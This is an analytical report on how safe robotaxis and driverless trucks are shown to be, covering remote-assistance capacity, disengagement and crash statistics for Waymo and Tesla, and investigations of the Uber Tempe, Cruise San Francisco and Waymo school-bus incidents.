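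Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles and have since relaxed the rule. It argues that Waymo's ratio of agents to cars proves the cars handle the vast majority of situations without asking for help, but the ratio is weaker evidence than that. Waymo's cars drive about four million miles a week, or 24,000 miles an hour. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 agents working without pause could answer 8,400 an hour, or one for every three miles driven. The true rate may be far lower, and Waymo says its cars resolve most requests themselves before an agent answers. But all seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars receive help.

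The one figure Motional released about its requests is that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% now. This is good evidence that the mix of problems has changed, but not that requests have become less frequent, because the obstacles' share could fall even if the total number of requests rose.

One person can serve many vehicles because requests are short and usually come at different times. Suppose each car in a fleet of 3,000 needs help once an hour on average, and each request takes a minute. The requests would keep 50 agents busy on average. If each of 70 agents looked after a separate group of 43 cars, an agent would be busy 71% of the time, so about 71% of requests would have to wait. If all 70 agents shared one queue, only about one request in 200 would have to wait, according to the standard formula for queues with random arrivals.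 Waymo pools its agents this way.

The calculation assumes that requests are independent. But a power cut that turns off the traffic lights in one district could make 600 cars request help within the same minute. The other 2,400 cars would still occupy 40 agents, leaving 30 to handle the surge. They would need 20 minutes to answer everyone, and the last cars might spend that time blocking a junction. If each car requested help again ten minutes after getting an answer, the queue would not clear until the lights came back. A blackout in San Francisco in December 2025 caused such a surge for Waymo.

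Hiring for the worst case would be expensive, since a company would need 640 agents instead of 70 to answer all 600 cars within a minute. It would be cheaper to make cars need less help in a blackout, or to take some off the road before the queue builds up. Zoox says in its letter that it can reduce the number of available robotaxis, bring in more staff or transfer requests between centres. A company planning to expand should test its remote operation against simultaneous requests, because months of ordinary service will mostly show how it handles requests that arrive independently.

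### Which failures a supervisor can catch

Human supervisors are most useful when they can see a failure and it develops slowly enough for them to correct it. If a car stops at a confusing set of cones, it can wait for a remote assistant. A car drifting slowly towards a row of parked vehicles needs an operator aboard, but one who is reasonably alert has several seconds to notice the drift and correct it.

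A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 14 metres to brake to a stop. If it fails to recognise a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, the operator has less than half a second to react, and most people would need longer even with a foot already over the brake. A remote assistant has no realistic chance of reacting in time. Some other failures, such as a brake fault that shows only when the car tries to stop, give no visible sign until it is too late.

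In supervised driving, most takeovers will involve failures that develop slowly, because operators have time to correct those. A falling number of takeovers is therefore good evidence that the car has fewer slow failures, but weak evidence about sudden ones, which may be too rare to have occurred yet. It could also mean that operators are missing more failures.

Lower speed gives the supervisor more time to react. At 25 km/h the car can brake to a stop in about 3.5 metres, so the supervisor has 2.4 seconds to respond to the same pedestrian 20 metres ahead. That is still tight for someone who trusts the car to brake, but an operator who is ready to step in could often prevent the collision. A developer that relies on human supervision therefore has a strong reason to keep early public tests slow, and to treat any increase in speed as a reduction in supervision, even if the same person stays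 in the seat.

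## Crash and intervention records from vehicle fleets

A supervised test fleet's two main records are of its crashes and its interventions. Crashes are rare, so people often judge a company's progress by how far its cars drive between interventions. California requires companies to report certain interventions, which it calls disengagements, and anyone can calculate their rate per mile.

### Why disengagement counts mislead

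A fleet's takeover rate depends on which takeovers the company counts. California's rules cover only certain safety-relevant ones, while *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) uses the word for every switch out of self-driving mode. The Waymo team found that fewer than one in 1,000 of these switches would have led to contact with another road user if the operator had not taken over. They list 29 such cases for 2019, so operators must have taken over at least 29,000 times that year, or about once every 210 miles.

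The number of takeovers also depends on the operators and the route. Suppose operators take over 1,000 times in a million miles, and ten of those takeovers prevent a crash. If the company tells them to be less cautious, takeovers might fall to 500 while the car makes as many dangerous errors as before. An easier route could have the same effect.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu et al., 2019) warns that treating the disengagement rate as a measure of safety is wrong and potentially dangerous, partly because it gives companies a reason to lower the rate instead of improving the car. The paper adds that better software probably makes operators less able to take over when needed, which would reduce the number of disengagements further.

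### Replaying the interventions

Counterfactual simulation replays a real intervention to estimate what would have happened without it. In the example above, it could separate the ten takeovers that mattered from the other 990.

Waymo's simulator starts with the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, together with the recorded sensor data, and runs the software version that was driving at the time. It then checks whether the simulated car would have overlapped with the recorded path of any other road user.

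An overlap in the simulation doesn't always mean a crash, because the other person might have reacted. Suppose the car begins to slow for a pedestrian near a crossing. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and keeps driving, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. In the simulation, the car continues to slow, and the driver behind follows the recorded path and runs into it, although a real driver would probably have braked. Waymo therefore replaces the recorded path with a model of how people brake and swerve, which it fitted to real crashes and near-crashes. If there is still contact, Waymo estimates its severity from the speed, the angle and what the car hit.

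Schwall and colleagues applied this method to 6.1 million supervised miles around Phoenix in 2019. They also included 65,000 driverless miles from 2019 and the first nine months of 2020. They found 18 actual contacts and 29 simulated ones, and expected none of the 47 to cause severe or life-threatening injuries.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled | 1 | 14 |
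| Sideswipe | 1 | 9 |
| Other | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |
| Serious enough to set off an airbag | 3 | 5 |

In all 14 actual rear-end contacts, another vehicle ran into the Waymo car, which an operator can do little to prevent. One of the vehicles was turning in 13 of the 14 simulated angled collisions, and an operator often has time to stop a bad turn or avoid another vehicle that is making one. A record of only the actual crashes would therefore have left out most of the junction crashes that the operators were preventing, and five of the eight most serious events.

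Eight airbag-level crashes in about 6.2 million miles is a rate of 1.3 per million miles, with a 95% interval of 0.6 to 2.6. Waymo's online data hub currently lists the same rate for human drivers in Phoenix. The roads and years differ, but this suggests that the 2019 software without its operators would have been about as safe as human drivers on this measure. Waymo's driverless cars in Phoenix have since averaged 0.3 per million miles.

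Waymo's simulations use the company's own models of human behavior, and each model produces a single reaction, although real people's reaction times vary. If slow reactions would turn 20% of near misses into crashes, a simulation that always uses an average reaction time may include none of those crashes. Schwall and colleagues describe the simulations as informative but not definitive.

### Extrapolating the trend

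Disengagement counts may be more useful for predicting how much more testing a company needs. Zhao and colleagues studied 51 months of Waymo's road tests using software reliability growth models, which engineers developed to predict failures in programs they are still fixing. A simple model might assume that the disengagement rate halves each time the total distance driven grows tenfold. If the car needs help every 1,000 miles after its first 100,000 miles, it would need help every 2,000 miles after a million miles and every 4,000 after ten million.

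Growth models that fit the same past data can make different predictions. Zhao and colleagues therefore check how well each model's earlier forecasts matched what happened next, rather than trusting one model in advance, and correct later forecasts for the errors they find. For example, if a model predicts the median distance to the next disengagement, half of the actual distances should be shorter than predicted. If 70% are shorter, the forecasts are too optimistic, and the analyst can reduce the next one accordingly.

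They conclude that growth models, with these checks, could help companies plan their testing. Even an accurate forecast of disengagements does not show how many crashes to expect.

### Waymo's driverless miles

Once the operator leaves, analysts can count actual crashes and compare them with those of human drivers. The comparison depends on the distance driven, which the United States doesn't require companies to report. Waymo publishes its distances, while other companies release very limited figures or none, so nearly all the evidence about driverless crash rates is about Waymo.

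In 2024, Waymo's researchers published a comparison with human drivers based on 7.1 million driverless miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) summarises the results as 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers would have had, and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police. At 56.7 million miles, Waymo had enough data to separate types of crash, and reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

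Later releases changed the main percentages very little:

| Driverless miles | Data to | Any injury | Airbag in any vehicle | Serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | 2023 | −80% | — | — |
| 170.7 million | December 2025 | −82% | −83% | −92% |
| 220 million | March 2026 | −82% | −82% | −94% |
| 271.3 million | June 2026 | −82% | −82% | −95% |

The December figures come from a Waymo update, the March figures from a blog post by Waymo (2026), and the June figures from the data hub. The hub's percentages also imply how many crashes each result is based on. The intervals below are calculated as if the human crash rate were known exactly, so they cover only chance variation in Waymo's crash count.

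| Outcome, to June 2026 | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |

With differences this large, luck is no longer a plausible explanation. The remaining doubt is about whether the expected numbers are right.

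Almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, 88 of 183, were rear-end collisions. Waymo had only 48% fewer of these than human drivers would have had, compared with 96% fewer at intersections (15 injury crashes instead of 404). A careful car can avoid most intersection collisions, but it can't control whether the driver behind it is paying attention.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and total miles driven in the counties where its cars operate. It excludes freeways, where it has driven too little for a comparison, and counts only passenger vehicles.

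The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100 miles. A robotaxi that crashes after 100 miles has done equally badly, so the fair human figure is one per 100 miles. Nationally, police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the lower figure makes the robotaxis look about 80% worse than they are.

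Waymo then corrects for injury crashes that are never reported to the police. It uses a national estimate that 32% go unreported, so it divides the police figure by 0.68. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be 74%. Waymo doesn't correct for unreported airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably biases those comparisons against its own cars.

Waymo makes a bigger adjustment for location, weighting the human crash rate in each part of a city by how much its own cars drive there. Because robotaxis drive mostly where people want rides, this raises the benchmark in dense cities. The benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's own rate is similar in both, at 0.67 and 0.56, so the reduction appears much larger in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%).

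One explanation is that crowded streets cause people to make mistakes that the software doesn't make. Another is that the weighting exaggerates the human rate in San Francisco. A cruder benchmark gives a rough idea of how much the weighting could matter. Across the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland, human drivers had 1.27 police-reported injury crashes per million miles off the freeways between 2022 and 2024. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 47% lower. This comparison understates Waymo's advantage because the human rate includes easier suburban roads and leaves out unreported crashes, so the true reduction is probably closer to 90% than to 47%.

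Waymo's data don't include a snowy city, and the benchmark can't adjust for time of day because the human mileage figures don't separate night from day. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) note that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance. The results therefore apply only to those roads. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that a robotaxi is as safe as a sober, attentive person.

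### Checks by outsiders

Waymo's own researchers wrote the studies above, and the company decides what to emphasise. In June 2025 it changed the data hub to focus on the most severe outcomes, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025). This makes sense because people report serious crashes more consistently, but it also moved attention away from police-reported crashes, for which the reduction at 7.1 million miles was smaller.

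The most useful outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US insurers fund. Self-driving companies had to report even a light touch to the federal regulator, which a human driver would never have mentioned to the police. To make the two sets of crashes comparable, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a paper not yet through peer review, removed minor crashes from the robotaxi figure instead of adding unreported ones to the human figure.

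Three researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024, involving several companies. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known company name on it. If no two researchers agreed, all three discussed the case. They kept 159 crashes, counting every "maybe" as a yes. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had covered about 50 million miles.

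The vehicles had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas, or 68% fewer (95% interval 60–75%). For injury crashes, the reduction was 81%. In seven of the 64 crashes, it wasn't clear whether anyone had been hurt. If someone was hurt in all seven, the reduction in injury crashes would be 72%.

Waymo's cars also ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Jang's study supports this without using mileage data, because it compares only the mix of crashes. In rear-end crashes above a set level of severity, self-driving cars hit another vehicle about one-eighth as often as they were hit, while human-driven vehicles do both equally often. When Jang left out Waymo, the ratio was about one-seventh, but the uncertainty interval ran from zero to almost one-half.

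Even outside researchers depend on companies for data. IIHS used mileage data from Waymo and crash descriptions written by the companies. Those descriptions can influence whoever reads them. Jang used a language model to sort the reports and checked its results against the recorded points of contact. In 26 crashes, the contact points showed that the self-driving car was the striking vehicle, but the model classified only seven that way. Researchers should therefore rely on physical facts, such as which part of the car was damaged, where they can. The mismatch doesn't mean that the companies invented anything, and leaving out a reportable crash would risk action by the regulator.

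Insurance claims do not depend on what people tell the police. The reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo on two studies that compared claims against Waymo with those against human drivers in the same areas. Over the first 3.8 million miles, property-damage claims were 76% lower and there were no injury claims. The second study, summarised in Jang's *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), covered 25.3 million miles and found nine property claims and two injury claims, reductions of 88% and 92%. Because there were only two injury claims, the 95% interval for the injury reduction is wide, at about 71% to 99%.

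The second study also compared Waymo with recent cars, which have better safety features than the average car on the road. The reductions were almost the same, at 86% and 90%, so Waymo's advantage is unlikely to come mainly from newer vehicles.

### Empty cars, new software and new cities

A driverless car can travel with nobody inside, so fewer people can get hurt when it crashes. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study were empty. In Jang's data from several companies, someone was hurt in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes overall, but in 44% of those with passengers aboard.

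As a rough estimate, if every Waymo car had carried passengers and injuries had risen in the same proportion, the reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 72%. Also removing the correction for unreported crashes would lower it to about 59%. That figure probably understates the reduction, since both adjustments go against Waymo, but it is still large.

Waymo has a good reply to this objection. Its airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off an airbag are also down by 82%. Not carrying a driver also benefits the public, although extra traffic from empty cars would offset part of that benefit.

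The 271 million miles were driven on many software versions, so the average doesn't describe any one of them. But about 100 million of those miles come from the first half of 2026, so old versions no longer dominate the record. The reduction in injury crashes has also stayed close to 80% since 2023, while the software, the cities and the size of the fleet all changed. This is evidence that Waymo's process for approving updates has worked so far.

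Waymo's most recent serious-injury results may be missing some crashes. The published percentages imply about three such crashes by December 2025 and still only three by June 2026, although human drivers would have had roughly 20 more in that time. Waymo's cars may have had no more, but a crash enters this category only once Waymo has a police report that confirms the severity, and some reports may not have arrived.

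An average over several cities can also hide a bad result in one of them. In his insurance paper, Jang estimates each city's crash rate as a weighted average:

estimate = Z × the city's own rate + (1 − Z) × the rate expected from the other cities.

Z, the weight the model gives to a city's own record, rises towards 1 as that record grows. With 116 million Waymo miles in four metropolitan areas, Z was between 0.12 and 0.46, so even after several years of driving, more than half the weight went to experience elsewhere. When Waymo has just arrived in a city, the estimate depends entirely on how similar that city is to the old ones.

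### Can 271 million miles settle the question of deaths?

RAND's method requires 275 million miles without a death, and Waymo has now driven 271 million miles. RAND's figure uses the national death rate, but the IIHS data allow a better comparison, with human drivers in the same urban areas, off the freeways. Those drivers were in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. This is about twice the national death rate, partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts once for each car. At this rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has driven.

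Waymo doesn't publish its fatal crashes as a separate figure. They are included in the three crashes with serious injury or death, so unless a police report is missing, there can be at most three. The conclusion depends on how many there are:

| Fatal crashes | Chance that average human drivers would do at least as well |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 6% |
| 3 | 15% |

Waymo could claim at 95% confidence that its cars are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers if they had been in zero or one, but not if they had been in two or three. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. That could change within a year, since the fleet drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

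Even a significant result would leave the size of the improvement very uncertain. A single fatal crash would be consistent with a reduction anywhere from 7% to more than 99%. The calculation also treats crashes as independent, which they wouldn't be if every car shared a dangerous software fault.

### Tesla in Austin

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with a small fleet of Model Y cars and invited passengers. An employee sat in the front passenger seat, ready to intervene. Within weeks, the federal regulator asked about videos of the cars braking suddenly and driving on the wrong side of the road, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. Tesla later opened the service to anyone with its app. In January 2026, it began running some of the cars without an employee inside, at first with other Tesla cars following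 them.

By then Tesla had reported 14 crashes. Many were minor, such as backing into a pole at 1 mph. But Tesla first reported one July crash as property damage only, then changed the report five months later to show that someone had needed hospital treatment, according to SoylentNews' *Tesla 'Robotaxi' adds 5 more crashes in Austin in a month*, a repost of an Electrek article. The article estimates that the fleet had covered about 800,000 miles by mid-January, roughly what 20 New York taxis would drive in that time.

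The article calculates one crash every 57,000 miles and concludes that Tesla's cars crash about eight times as often as human drivers. Jacobs's *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* reaches a similar result from the first nine crashes. Both use a human figure of one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, which counts crashes rather than the vehicles involved. Counting vehicles instead reduces the ratio from eight or nine to about five. Many of the 14 crashes were also probably too minor for a human driver to report.

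Waymo's reports to the same regulator are a better comparison. Waymo had 372 driverless crashes in 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million, including the minor ones that Teoh and colleagues removed. Tesla's 14 crashes in 800,000 miles work out to 17.5 per million, with a 95% interval of 10 to 29. Tesla had monitors aboard, and the regulator had raised the threshold for reporting minor damage just before Tesla's service began. Both should have lowered Tesla's count.

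However, the 800,000 miles cover only paid trips, while Waymo's total includes the miles its cars drive empty. If Tesla's cars drove as far empty as they did with passengers, their rate would be 8.75 per million miles, close to Waymo's. The record gives grounds for concern, but it doesn't establish that Tesla's cars were worse, or by how much.

Tesla could settle some of this by publishing its total mileage and its crash descriptions. It marked all 14 descriptions as confidential business information, and SoylentNews reports that no other self-driving company did this systematically. Without the descriptions, people outside Tesla and the regulator can't use the IIHS method to decide which crashes a human driver would have reported, or tell whether the software caused a crash or the monitor intervened too late.

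In July 2026, Tesla's head of AI said that its cars had driven more than 380,000 miles without supervision and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). "Notable" has no standard meaning. If it means a crash that a human driver would report to the police, the IIHS figures imply that ordinary drivers in Austin would average about 1.3 such crashes over that distance and would have none about 27% of the time. A clean record over this distance is therefore weak evidence that the cars are as safe as human drivers, let alone safer.

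Tesla has since started a service in Austin with the Cybercab, its purpose-built driverless car. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counted eight crashes in its first two months, up to mid-November. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that four happened in driverless service at no more than about 8 km/h, while the two that caused injuries happened in high-speed tests with a driver aboard. Eight crashes could be a very bad record or an ordinary one, depending on how far the cars had driven.

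*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter strongly critical of Tesla, reports that robotaxi crashes have recently grown faster than miles driven, and that remote operators intervened five times in the latest batch of crash reports. If so, analysts need to know whether the software or the remote operator was driving at impact, since a crash under remote control is evidence about a different system than a crash under software control.

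Waymo's early record in Austin shows that much of this uncertainty comes from the size of the fleet. By the end of 2024, Waymo had driven 555,000 driverless miles there and had two crashes of a kind that a human driver might have reported, which put its rate 3% above the human rate. The 95% interval ran from about one-eighth of the human rate to almost four times it. After 21 million miles in the city, Waymo's injury-crash rate was 84% below its benchmark. Records from a fleet as small as Tesla's can show that a car crashes every few thousand miles, but not whether it is as safe as a human driver or twice as safe.

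### Driverless trucks

Trucks have an even shorter public record. Aurora began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, but soon put a non-driving observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request. The company reported passing 100,000 driverless miles that October. Even if there were no crashes in those miles, the rule of three would exclude only crash rates higher than one per 33,000 miles. An average human driver would have a 67% chance of driving 100,000 miles without a crash, based on the IIHS rate of four crashes per million miles on city streets. The chance would be higher on a motorway, where crashes are usually less frequent.

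Trucks could build a record quickly because they can drive at high speed for most of the day. A truck that averages 60 mph for 20 hours a day covers 438,000 miles a year, about as much as six New York taxis. A hundred of them would drive 275 million miles in a little over six years. But if they all used the same road between Dallas and Houston, those miles would be strong evidence of how safely they drive on that road and much weaker evidence of how safely they would drive on a mountain pass in winter.

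## Accidents and breakdowns during staged rollouts

Fleet records show how often cars crash, but not how a particular failure got past the tests, the software and the human supervisors. Investigations of single events are better evidence of how that happens. The five cases below come from different stages of rollout.

| Case | Stage | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, March 2018 | Road testing with one safety operator aboard | A pedestrian died |
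| Cruise, San Francisco, October 2023 | Driverless operation | A pedestrian suffered serious injuries |
| Waymo and school buses, Austin, 2025–26 | Driverless public service | No collisions by January 2026 |
| Waymo, San Francisco, December 2025 | Driverless public service | Stalled cars added to gridlock |
| Baidu, Wuhan, March 2026 | Driverless public service with a large fleet | Stranded passengers and blocked roads |

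### Uber in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents and recommends changes but doesn't assign legal fault.

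The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away. The software then kept reclassifying her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between stationary and moving along the next lane |
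| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object. A single position doesn't show speed or direction, so after most reclassifications the software treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new, stationary object. It also couldn't assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk.

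By the time the software predicted a collision, avoiding it required harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber had programmed a one-second pause for such emergencies, because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The operator was supposed to take over during the pause, but the car didn't signal when it began. If the car still couldn't avoid the crash after the pause, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually instead of braking as hard as it could. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact.

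The pause sounds like the fatal mistake, but removing it alone would have changed little. When it began, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second (43 mph), about 22.3 metres from the point of impact. With steady braking at rate a over distance d, a car starting at speed v hits at

impact speed = √(v² − 2ad).

Immediate braking at Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared would have reduced the impact speed to √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3) ≈ 7.8 metres per second, or about 17 mph, instead of the actual 39 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph. Uber later removed the pause before braking and made the build-up limit four times higher, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph. The software would have had to predict her path sooner to avoid the crash.

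Uber's modified Volvo came with its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off in self-driving mode. The Volvo system's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its braking system on, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

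Uber could have anticipated this hazard, because its operators routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber also trained these operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that acted as jaywalkers. Testing the software with a dummy pushing a bicycle might have exposed the fault.

Ordinary driving had not done so, although Uber's cars had completed the 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times. By the rule of three, that many trips without a death exclude only death rates above about one per 190,000 miles, nearly 500 times the human rate. This weak evidence also applied only to the car under its operators' supervision.

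### The operator and the company

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for about a third of the time the vehicle was moving. She last looked down six seconds before the impact, for five seconds. Records show her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone.

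The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Attention would not have guaranteed either outcome, since more than a quarter of the drivers in the Volvo track experiments hit an obstacle while looking at it.

Uber had also weakened its supervision. Until autumn 2017, it put two people in each car. The second mainly recorded unusual events on a laptop, but could also spot a hazard or notice that the driver wasn't watching the road. Uber then removed the second person and had the driver record events on a simpler tablet, so it could run more test cars with the same staff.

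A camera in the car filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban, dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had driven the route 73 times in self-driving mode and had received an award for her performance.

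Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no one whose only job was to assess the risks of road testing. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak supervision of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly while impaired by drugs.

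Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged the operator, Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, NHPR reported. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer argued that without a second employee in the car, a crash was only a matter of time.

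The prosecutor had a point, because Vasquez had broken a clear rule for much of the trip. But the NTSB's review of the research found that people are consistently poor at monitoring automation for failures, especially when failures are rare. Only Uber could have kept the second operator, reviewed the recordings or made Volvo's brakes compatible with its own system. If the law punishes only the operator, a company has less reason to check whether its operators are an effective safeguard.

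After the crash, Uber stopped road testing for nine months. It resumed on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, with Volvo's emergency braking on and two people in each car. When the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor. Uber also changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software recognised Herzberg from 88 metres and braked in time. This shows that Uber fixed the known fault, but replaying one crash doesn't show whether the software would prevent others, especially when the engineers already know what happened.

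### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a car in the next lane run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car, which had no one aboard, hit her, stopped and then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Exponent concluded that the car could not have predicted the first collision, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The car moved afterwards because its software lost track of where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her and had the wrong position for the car itself. IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* explains that the software classified the impact as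 a side collision, after which it was programmed to pull over instead of making an emergency stop.

Pulling over makes sense after a scrape with another car, because it clears the lane. The question is how certain the software should be that nobody is under the car. It should move only if

probability of a trapped person × harm from dragging them < harm from blocking the lane.

If dragging someone is, say, 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes, the car should move only if the probability that someone is there is below 0.01%. The probability can't be that low when the car has just detected a pedestrian in front of it and then registered an impact.

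Developers could have tested what the car does after hitting a pedestrian without predicting this exact chain of events, which would have been hard to foresee. Many collision tests measure whether the car avoids a crash or how hard it hits, so they end at the first impact and miss any error that comes afterwards. A safety operator would probably have realised that someone was under the car and kept it still.

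California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, one reason the department gave was that the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the accident.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct. According to Luu's summary of the firm's report, Cruise's leaders and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by that morning. Cruise planned to disclose it by showing officials the full video. But connection problems sometimes kept officials from seeing the dragging, and Cruise's staff didn't describe it, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*.

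Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence didn't establish an intent to mislead. But the firm didn't interview the regulators, as Luu points out, so its account of those meetings comes from one side. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes that the firm's clients include General Motors as well as Cruise, and that its report leaves out General Motors' internal discussions. He also notes that Cruise did mention the dragging in a later written report to NHTSA. According to Koopman (2024), Exponent's technical analysis is public only in redacted form, which limits what other developers can learn from it.

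Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi programme in December 2024. The car would not have dragged the woman if it had made a correct emergency stop. Cruise might also have kept its permits if it had given regulators a full account the next morning. Regulators can't judge whether a company is ready for more cars if they can't rely on its account of a crash.

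### Waymo and the school buses

NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2,000 Waymo cars after a September 2025 media report showed one passing a stopped school bus in Atlanta, according to Asianet Newsable's *After NHTSA, US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Behavior*. Most of the cases documented since then come from Austin. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children with its signals on.

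On 5 November, Waymo wrote to the Austin school district that software updates had resolved the problem of its robotaxis illegally passing stopped school buses. The district then recorded five more violations, according to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet. In one, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. On 10 December, Waymo told NHTSA that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles for a software update. By then, Texas officials had reported at least 19 violations since the start of the school year, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

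If five of those 19 came after the November letter, about 14 came in the 11 weeks before it and five in the next five weeks or less, which is roughly one a week in both periods. The numbers are too small to tell whether the update made a modest improvement, but it hadn't solved the problem.

The recall didn't stop Waymo cars from passing stopped school buses either. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the arms were still out, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

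Unlike in Tempe, where the software had failed and a person needed to act, the software here had stopped the car and a person's mistake set it moving again. Retraining or dismissing the assistant would leave in place a design in which one wrong answer can overrule a safe stop. The software could instead accept a "yes" immediately but require its own sensors to confirm a "no". The car would wait unnecessarily at some buses, but that is a small drawback compared with the risk to a child.

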